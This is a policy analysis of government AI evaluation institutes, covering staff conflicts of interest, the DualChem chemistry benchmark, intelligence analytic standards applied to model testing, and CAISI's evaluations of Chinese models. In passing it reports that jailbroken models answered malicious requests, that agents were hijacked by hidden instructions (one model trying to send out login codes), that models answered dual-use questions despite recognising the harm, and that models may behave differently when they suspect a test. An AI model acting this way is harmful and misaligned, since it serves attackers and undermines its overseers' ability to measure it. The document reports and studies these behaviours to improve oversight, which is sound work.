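Paul Christiano, the American center's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Jade Leung of UK AISI worked there too. People also move from institutes to companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic after she left in 2025.

Institute staff who used to work for an AI developer may still own shares in it or think well of their old colleagues. American law regulates such financial interests more strictly than personal loyalties. Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects their financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. It also covers the financial interests of a company with which the official is negotiating for a job, but not those of a company where the official only hopes to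 work someday.

The executive branch's ethics rules address officials' loyalty to companies that employed them in the past year. If a reasonable person would doubt an official's impartiality, the official should stay out of a case involving such a company unless the agency gives permission. This rule would probably have kept Collin Burns away from Anthropic evaluations for a year, had he stayed as director. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so the one-year period had passed before he joined the institute.

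Britain's Business Appointment Rules can require former civil servants to seek permission for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. Neither institute seems to publish which staff have stood aside from which evaluations, so outsiders cannot check how well these rules work.

Recusal, meaning that someone steps aside from a case, has a weakness peculiar to model evaluations. A former Anthropic researcher might stay out of every test of an Anthropic model but still help to test OpenAI's. If that report uses an Anthropic model as a comparator, the researcher's choices about prompts and tools could affect how Anthropic looks. An institute should therefore recuse staff who have a conflict of interest over any comparator, as well as over the model under test.

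A complete ban on people from industry would exclude too much expertise. Suppose five people at an institute can run a difficult biological evaluation, and three of them have each worked for a different developer. A ban would leave two. If each of the three instead stayed out only of cases involving their former employer, four people could test a model from any one of those developers, though fewer could if the test also compared it with models from the other two. People from industry also tend to know how companies prepare models for tests, which can help an institute detect unfair preparation.

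There is no public evidence that any of these people slanted a finding. A written recusal rule that applied to every company would also make it harder for officials to exclude someone for political reasons, as the White House may have done with Burns.

### DualChem, a benchmark built with a company

On 28 October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standard set of test questions for AI models) and its first developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem contains 600 realistic questions whose answers could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

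Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Their assessments of how serious a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

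With 600 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the gap between the typical and the best models is much too large to be chance. It is less clear what the scores mean for safety. Scale wants to know how much "uplift" a model gives a novice, and the model's accuracy on written questions is at best indirect evidence of that. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing novices who had the model with novices who did not.

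The partnership began in February 2025 under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal body and a company do research together. According to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, the government chose chemistry as the subject and should interpret the results and make the policy decisions. That still leaves important choices with the partner that builds the test, because whoever writes the questions and sets the correct answers decides what counts as a dangerous capability.

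Scale also has its own interests. It sells testing services to governments and companies, and Fenkell told FedScoop that it could repeat the exercise in any field the government wanted. In June 2025, four months after the partnership began, Meta bought 49% of Scale. Meta develops frontier models, so one of the companies being tested now has a large stake in the company that writes the tests. Nobody has reported that Meta saw the questions or influenced the scores.

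Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train their models on it. Fenkell is right that models do better on tests they have already seen. But the secrecy also prevents outside chemists from checking whether the questions are sound or favour a particular company's models. CAISSI could ask chemists with no ties to a developer to inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. It could also write some of the questions itself and never show them to Scale. If a model did much better on Scale's questions than on the center's, the center would know something was wrong.

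NIST also lists a similar research agreement between the center and OpenMined, a nonprofit, so the center's partners are not all companies with a commercial interest in testing. NIST's list of the center's news does not include DualChem, the center's joint project with Scale, so Scale published the results, much as developers publish institute findings in their cards.

### Remedies and objections to them

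The easiest remedy would be **a public log of company comments**. For each report, the institute would record what the company asked it to change, the company's stated reason, and how the institute responded. An entry might read, "The company asked us to remove the success rate for task 14 as commercially sensitive. We refused." British statistical bodies already do a milder version of this by publishing lists of the officials who see certain figures early.

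A log of companies' requests could expose a vulnerability before the company had fixed it, but the institute could delay publishing that entry. Companies might also avoid the log by making their requests by phone, which is a harder problem to solve. A rule that staff must log calls would help, but it would depend on staff who want to keep the company's goodwill. A company could also refuse access unless the institute dropped the log. The British and American institutes could resist that demand more easily if they adopted the same rule together.

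**Compulsory access** would stop companies from threatening to withhold their next model. The European Commission has the power to require access, and American lawmakers have proposed bills to create a similar one. But a law can more easily make a company hand over a model than make its engineers helpful. In its summary, Burges Salmon credits the 2025 discoveries partly to live signals from OpenAI's filters and sustained contact with the company. A resentful developer could supply the model but answer only the questions the law required.

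Britain would face a further problem because the models it most wants to test belong to American companies. If British law had required Anthropic to provide Mythos 5.1 in September, while the White House was asking the company to withhold it, Anthropic could not have complied with both governments.

An AI company can choose its own outside auditor. To address this problem, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in (**pooled fees**), and decide which auditor examines which company (**neutral assignment**).

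An auditing firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be gentle. The plan to assign audits neutrally would change that incentive. If a clearinghouse chose at random among five accredited firms, each would have a one-in-five chance of the next job, however harsh its last report had been. The plan does not require a lottery, and pure chance might send a chemistry audit to cyber specialists. Choosing at random among firms with the right skills would avoid that. An institute could assign its own staff the same way if it had enough qualified people.

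Garcia and Siegel Singh overstate the problem when they write that safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies and the vendors they select, since the American and British institutes also test models. Their argument for using private auditors is stronger. They expect government oversight to become less neutral because of *Slaughter* and other recent Supreme Court decisions on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be a government body, so a president who could replace its leaders could influence which auditors it accredited and where it sent them.

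The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. A company that disliked its audits could leave and stop paying, so it would keep some of the bargaining power that the plan is supposed to remove. The paper compares the plan to financial auditing, in which an independent board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the firms that check public companies' accounts. But the board gets most of its money from fees that the law requires companies to pay.

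## What do intelligence analytic standards require?

A minister or a company can distort a finding by influencing how the institute words it, even if the test score stays the same. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) has set common rules on wording and reasoning for American intelligence agencies since 2007. The directive does not apply to CAISI, which is part of a standards agency, but most of it would suit model evaluations.

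### Why American intelligence has written standards

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and probably had chemical weapons. All three judgments were wrong. The president appointed the WMD Commission to find out why, and its *Case Study* traces much of the error to analysts who had stopped questioning their reasonable assumption that Iraq, which had hidden weapons before, was hiding them again.

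When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that it wanted them to enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and analysts dismissed this as a cover story, so they treated even evidence against their theory as support for it. Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The agencies did not tell policymakers how thin their evidence was.

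The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. It blamed poor collection and poor working methods, which the profession calls "tradecraft". It had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding does not contradict Curlee's account of the Pentagon office that bypassed the analysts. The standards therefore respond to poor methods, and they may be more reliable at catching careless analysis than at stopping a minister who is determined to interfere.

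Congress passed its intelligence reform law in December 2004, before the commission reported. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for keeping finished analysis objective and politically independent. That person may not help write any of it. Their reviews should check whether a report describes the reliability of its sources, expresses uncertainty, separates evidence from assumptions and, where appropriate, considers alternatives. These four checks became the first four of the directive's nine tradecraft standards.

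In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024) recalls carrying out the reform as the first deputy director for analysis. He thinks most of the requirements repackaged what good analysts already did. Many analysts still resented them because the law seemed to blame everyone for the mistakes of a few.

Britain adopted a similar remedy after a similar failure. Lord Butler's 2004 review criticised the government's public dossier on Iraq for not making clear the limits of the intelligence behind it. The government then created a professional head of intelligence analysis, whose office sets common standards and a scale of probability terms for British assessments.

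### What ICD 203 contains

The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It sets five standards for every analytic product:

- **Objective.** Analysts must know their own assumptions and consider contrary information.
- **Independent of political consideration.** They must not shape an assessment for "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint".
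- **Timely.** The assessment must reach its readers while they can still act on it.
- **Based on all available sources.** Analysts should also identify important gaps and work with collectors to fill them.
- **Consistent with the tradecraft standards**, of which there are nine.

The fourth standard would require an evaluation institute to report when it had asked a developer for a model without safeguards and received only the public version.

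The directive also defines words such as "likely" on a seven-band scale. An analyst may use either of two sets of terms but should not mix them. Britain's scale also has seven bands, with deliberate gaps between them.

| American terms | Probability | Nearest British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
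| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

Analysts would describe a 42% risk as "unlikely" under US intelligence standards but as a "realistic possibility" under British ones. UK AISI and the American center publish joint assessments, so they would need to agree on one scale or give the percentages.

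Another rule forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence reflects the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Someone who has examined a coin carefully can be highly confident that it has a roughly even chance of landing heads. But a reader of "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" may think "moderate" makes the attack less likely, when the analyst meant only that the sources were limited.

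Finally, the directive requires each agency to review its own finished products against the standards and report on this every year. ODNI also reviews products from all the agencies, on topics it selects annually, and evaluates hundreds of them, according to its *Objectivity*. Analysts who suspect bias can complain confidentially to an ombuds.

Outsiders see little of the results. Fingar's office gave Congress one combined report and told each agency its own strengths and weaknesses privately, to avoid hostile comparisons between them. Several agencies then accepted help, which they might not have done after a public ranking. But outsiders could not tell which agency was doing badly.

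A December 2025 law ended the requirement that the director brief the intelligence committees each year on the product reviews, according to the amended U.S. Code. The law also requires agencies to provide separate annual training on ICD 203, which they could previously fold into other courses. This training requirement expires in December 2027. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), the law also includes an annual survey of staff on analytic objectivity.

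A directive is easier to change than a law because the executive branch can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a clause that would write ICD 203 into law.

### The nine tradecraft standards in a model evaluation

Each of the nine has a fairly direct equivalent in model testing.

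| Tradecraft standard | What an evaluator would report |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality of sources and methods | The model version, who supplied it, the length and limits of access, and whether the model may have trained on the test questions |
| 2. Express uncertainty and explain it | An interval around the score, and separately the institute's confidence in its method |
| 3. Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments | The score in one sentence, and in another the reasons for thinking that it predicts real attacks |
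| 4. Analyse alternatives | Whether a failure means "the model cannot" or "we did not elicit it" |
| 5. Show relevance to the customer and address implications | What the result means for a decision the reader faces |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | One main message at the start, with any contrary results acknowledged |
| 7. Explain change or consistency | A comparison with the last evaluation, including any change in tasks or settings |
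| 8. Make accurate judgments | A prediction clear enough for later events to prove it wrong |
| 9. Use effective visual information | Charts that show the intervals as well as the scores |

For **sourcing**, an evaluator should record the model's hosting provider and settings as well as its name and version. NAAIMES, the institutes' international network, warned in its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, that two hosting companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

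Another problem is contamination, in which a model has trained on the test questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

Intelligence analysts must also consider whether an adversary is deceiving their source. Evaluators now face a similar problem, because a model may behave differently when something in the task suggests that it is a test. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any time the model remarks that it may be in a test, and cautions that a model may notice this without mentioning it.

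**Alternative explanations** matter most when a model does badly, because a refusal, a broken tool or weak elicitation can look like a lack of skill. Evaluators can check for some of these by reading transcripts and rerunning a sample with more resources. The aluminium tubes case shows the danger of skipping such checks. An institute that expected a model to be weak could attribute every failure to inability and every success to luck, so no result would change its mind.

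Under the directive, analysts should identify "indicators", meaning observations that would change their judgment. An evaluator could write in advance that the institute would withdraw its claim that the model is weak if ten times the computing budget doubled the score.

**Explaining change** requires comparing models under the same test conditions. If an institute doubles its computing budget between two evaluations and the newer model scores higher, the cause may be a better model or the larger budget. Rerunning the older model with the new budget would separate the two explanations, if the institute still has access to that model.

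### Twelve tasks out of forty

Imagine that a developer lends an institute an unreleased model for six days. The institute gives it 40 cyber tasks, each of which imitates one step in breaking into a company's network, and the model solves 12. The developer's previous model solved 9 of the same tasks under the same conditions. A careless author might write:

> The model solved only 30% of cyber tasks. We have high confidence that it is unlikely to help attackers break into defended networks. It is little better than its predecessor.

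The word "only" adds a judgment to what looks like a statement of fact. The second sentence combines confidence with likelihood, and its author may have picked "unlikely" because 30% falls in that band of the table. But 30% is the share of tasks the model solved, not the probability that it will help an attacker. The author also assumes, without saying so, that these tasks resemble attacks on defended networks, and omits the test conditions.

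An author who followed the standards might write:

> The model can carry out some steps of a network break-in, but our test does not show how many more it could manage with greater effort. It solved 12 of 40 tasks (30%), each of which imitated one such step. The 95% interval for tasks of this kind is about 18% to 45%. The developer gave us a near-final version for six days, with its safeguards off. We allowed one attempt per task and a fixed computing budget. A larger budget is likely to raise the score, as it has for earlier models. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because we did not try a larger budget here. We would change our main message if the model scored above 50% with ten times the budget. We assume that success on single steps partly predicts success in whole attacks, which we did not test. If we are wrong, the score could overstate or understate the danger. The previous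 model solved 9 of the same tasks under the same conditions, and the difference may be due to chance.

The second version is several times longer, and a busy minister may read only its first two sentences. The main message comes first for that reason, and those sentences are accurate on their own. A strict grader might still mark the summary down on the eighth standard, under which analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. The author has not said whether defended networks are in danger, which is what the minister wants to know.

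The caution about the previous model is justified even in the case most favourable to the new model, where it solved the same nine tasks and three more. If the two models were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The same model would then solve all three such tasks one time in four.

### What the interval leaves out

The summary uses a Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples. Where *p* is the score, *n* the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for 95% coverage, it is:

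(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 40, the Wilson interval is 0.318 ± 0.137, or about 18% to 45%. The simpler method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 16% to 44%, which is close enough here. But if a model solves none of the 40 tasks, the simpler method gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the model was certain never to succeed. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0% to 9%.

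The interval covers sampling error. If the institute repeatedly drew 40 tasks at random from a large pool and tested the model the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's success rate on the whole pool. The formula uses only the number of tasks and successes, so the interval does not account for any other source of error.

**Weak elicitation** is one such error. Perhaps the model could have solved half the tasks with better prompts and a larger budget. If so, the true figure of 50% lies outside the interval, and testing more tasks in the same way would not correct the error. With 120 successes in 400 tasks, the interval would narrow to between 26% and 35%, which still excludes 50%.

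**Unrepresentative tasks** can cause an error in the opposite direction. Of the 40 tasks, 20 might be short and 20 long, with the model solving 11 of the short ones and 1 of the long ones. If 90% of the work in a real attack resembled the long tasks, the weighted success rate would be 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5%, or 10%, which is also outside the interval.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces AI 800-3, addresses part of this problem by distinguishing two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval of 18% to 45% applies to generalized accuracy if the 40 tasks fairly represent that population.

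The choice also affects comparisons between models. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the calculation for generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions were on the test. There may therefore be good evidence that Model A beat Model B on the test, but not that Model A is better at that kind of task.

AI 800-3 recommends considering a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, and demonstrates it with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method separates differences between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems but answered individual questions more consistently in one set than in the other.

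This difference matters to an attacker who can retry. A model that always solves the same 12 tasks and never the other 28 gains nothing from more attempts, but a model with a 30% chance on every task would probably solve nearly all 40 if given ten attempts at each. The institute in the example allowed one attempt per task, so it cannot tell these two models apart.

### What evaluators already have, and what ICD 203 would add

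The network's members reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting in December 2025 and published it in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets it out in eight areas. Evaluators should state their purpose before testing and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They should fit the elicitation to the purpose, check the quality of results, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also include uncertainty estimates and consider different languages and cultures.

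This largely overlaps with the directive's standards on sources, uncertainty and clear argument. The July guidance is more detailed. It recommends that evaluators improve their prompts on one set of tasks and report results only from another, because tuning prompts on the reported tasks can inflate the score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final result.

That advice is sound, but following it makes a small test less precise. An institute with 40 tasks might keep only 10 for the final score. If the model solved 3 of them, the score would still be 30%, but the interval would widen to between 11% and 60%. The institute would lose most of its precision in exchange for better elicitation, and could regain it only by adding tasks.

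NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which the experiments and even a draft of the report are approved before the model arrives. This gives evaluators a protection that intelligence analysts seldom have, because analysts do not control when events happen. If an institute agreed on the structure and wording of its summary in advance, leaving blanks for the numbers, anyone comparing the draft with the final version could see a change that an official had requested later.

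But the July document explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* comes closer because it describes a third part on analysing and reporting results, though its practices are voluntary.

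ICD 203 would add rules for drawing conclusions about the world from a score. Evaluators would have to use fixed terms for likelihood, name the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and tell readers when their judgment has changed. Grading would add a regular check on whether authors follow the rules, which the institutes' guidance also lacks. The evidence is mixed on whether such checks have improved intelligence analysis.

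The clearest difference is that none of the network's eight areas mentions political independence. The July guidance even advises evaluators to consider "potential business and policy objectives" when they define a test, which is reasonable advice for a company choosing a product but riskier for a government body whose minister has a policy to defend. NIST has also announced that the American center will "advocate for U.S. interests" within the network. NIST was describing negotiations over methods, which is different from slanting a result, but the same staff negotiate the methods and produce the results.

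The administration could apply ICD 203 to the center by designating it part of the intelligence community. Cairncross's proposed evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence would presumably have been subject to the directive from the start. Either arrangement would place the testers in a more secretive system. The text of the standards is public, so CAISSI could avoid that by adopting them voluntarily and asking graders from outside the authoring team to apply them.

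### Demands that could invite pressure

Some of the directive's requirements give officials a respectable reason to interfere. For example, officials can dispute which probability term applies when an estimate falls near the boundary between two. Nobody can distinguish a 44% risk from a 46% one, but the first is "unlikely" and the second a "roughly even chance". An official who prefers the milder term can ask for it without asking anyone to lie. Printing the estimated range beside the term would make the change less useful to the official.

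**Timeliness** requires analysts to follow their customers' schedules. A ministry could ask for a report before a summit, leaving the testers two days for elicitation instead of ten. The model would probably appear less capable, even though nobody had altered the conclusion. An institute could meet the deadline with a finding labelled as interim and publish the full result later.

Considering **alternative explanations** can improve a finding or blur it. Whenever a result is unwelcome, an official can suggest one more explanation, such as contamination or an unrealistic task. Each suggestion may be fair, but if the institute adds these doubts only to reports that embarrass the government, readers will trust those reports less than the others. The institute would do better to check the same list of explanations for every model, including those with welcome scores.

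Customer relevance is the most dangerous of ICD 203's nine tradecraft standards for an evaluation institute. It says analysts should address "factors affecting opportunities for action", and the network has been moving in a similar direction. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper by the French institute, INESIA, on what to test when resources are short. INESIA recommends first asking what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

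Requiring an evaluation to inform a decision is useful for a single evaluation, because it stops an institute from spending a month on a result nobody will use. But if the same requirement determined which models to test, a government could keep models off the list by declining to make decisions about them. For example, if a government had ruled out any action on domestic models, evaluating them would inform no decision. An institute could guard against this by running a fixed set of core tests on every major model it can obtain, and using the customer's priorities only to decide what to add.

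## Do American evaluations of Chinese models meet those standards?

CAISI describes its tests of Chinese models carefully, but it seldom explains why a result or a whole topic changes from one report to the next. The series began with a political instruction. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party "talking points", as quoted by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. CAISI has since published at least six evaluations of Chinese models.

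### A political question and an objective answer

Even when a politician chooses what to test, testers can prevent the politician's motive from influencing the score. If they are asked whether a Chinese model repeats Communist Party positions, they can write the questions and marking rules before they see any output, put the same questions to American models, and publish the result whatever it is.

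A set of accurate findings can still mislead. If five Chinese and five American models each have two serious faults, and an institute tests only the Chinese ones, the public record will list ten faults in Chinese models and none in American ones, even though no report contains an error to correct.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford complains that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. Hartford makes uncensored models and calls CAISI's first report a "hit piece", but the complaint has some merit. CAISI did ask American models the same questions about China, but a model that repeated the US government's positions on other subjects would have passed.

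### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results from 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that the center built with universities and other agencies. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the testers ran the downloaded models themselves instead of using DeepSeek's own service. Hartford accuses the center of conflating the app, which sends data to China, with the downloadable model, which does not, though the tests themselves kept the two separate.

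NIST announced that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cyber. That is a relative difference. In a table that CAISI published in December 2025, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 54.8%. Opus 4 therefore solved 22% more tasks, but the gap was only 12 percentage points. The cyber gap was large on either measure, with GPT-5 solving 73.5% of the tasks on the Cybench test and V3.1 solving 40%.

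The comparator mattered a great deal. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American model in that table with downloadable weights, on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only the two cyber tests. CAISI chose to compare the best with the best, which is reasonable if the question is who leads. Someone choosing between these two open models would have wanted a different headline. (Hartford is wrong to say that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model.)

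The cost finding rests on a comparison of just two models, in which GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 across 13 benchmarks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI picked a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged the limits of doing so. NIST nevertheless put the result under the heading "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", which implies that it had tested several.

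DeepSeek did worst on security. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. Ticong reports some of the underlying rates, including that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

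To test for censorship, the center asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" misleading party narratives as the American models. That ratio sounds worse than the underlying rates. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

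Ticong infers that the censorship is part of the model and not a filter added by DeepSeek's service. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates that inference. The researchers put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to R1 and to a set of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed markedly from those of the other models, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. The researchers warn that the result might have been different with Eastern comparison models.

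Lutnick went further than the testers. NIST's release quotes him as concluding that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI wrote in the report, as quoted by Daily Security Review, that growing use of these models "may pose a risk", and the testers called their findings preliminary. They had examined one company, so they had no basis for a conclusion about foreign AI in general. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. Lawmakers are entitled to use a finding that way, but NIST made it harder for them to tell the finding from Lutnick's opinion by printing his opinion above the results.

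### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

CAISI (2026) concluded on 1 May that DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The testers ran the model on servers they rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and used nine benchmarks in five fields. GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Benchmark | Field | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
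|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% (estimated from a sample of tasks) | 71% | 39 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% | 3 |
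| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

To combine these scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assumes that model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, that task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and that the model solves the task with probability

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving. V4 Pro's results most resembled those of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

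The best technical criticism came from Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. They point out that three benchmarks produce most of the difference. The table supports this, with an average gap of 35 points on the top three rows and 4 points on the other six. CAISI also gave each field equal weight, and two of those three benchmarks are each the only benchmark in its field. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, the top three would account for half the weight. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, which uses a similar statistical method on other benchmarks, the lag is three to seven months.

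The eight-month estimate could still be right. Every model that CAISI listed scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly have revealed a gap. Developers also could not easily have trained on two of the three decisive benchmarks. And CAISI states that it committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI elicited the models' abilities. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code. Better tools would reduce the lag only if they helped V4 Pro more than its American rivals. Brand, who wrote most of the critique, thinks open models are less far behind than Lambert does. CAISI does not appear to have replied.

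The center could have been fairer to DeepSeek's claims. It wrote that the company's data put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. But DeepSeek conceded a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" in its technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On that basis, the company's and the center's estimates were two to five months apart, not six.

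On cost, CAISI reached the opposite result from the year before. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or charged significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers bill, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Excluding the expensive American models made V4 Pro less likely to come out cheaper. The difference was much larger with another American model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long cyber exercise cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, at list prices.

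### GLM and Kimi, summer 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

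CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. This is sound practice, and CAISI explains it. But the public cannot use those versions, while anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the practical gap for an ordinary attacker would be smaller than the measured one.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint study that came between this report and the one on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The two institutes finished the study within a week of Kimi K3's release. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

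Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes took this as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, and listed ways the simulation was easier than reality, such as the absence of defenders. This is close to the ICD 203 standard, under which analysts should state their judgments clearly and explain the assumptions behind them.

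### Measured against the standards

CAISI does well on **sourcing**. It usually names the version, hardware, settings and budget, and its GLM-5.2 report explains that the testers ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to serve the same one to its users. The Kimi K3 study is weaker because its text never names the American models that averaged 28.5 steps.

CAISI's checks for configuration errors also don't involve using tools over many steps. For V4 Pro, the testers reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For GLM-5.2, they added a mathematics test. These checks could therefore have missed a fault in how the agent program handled a Chinese model's tool calls. Two of the three benchmarks with the biggest gaps, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, depend on multi-step tool use. Reproducing one of the developer's agent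 scores would be a better check.

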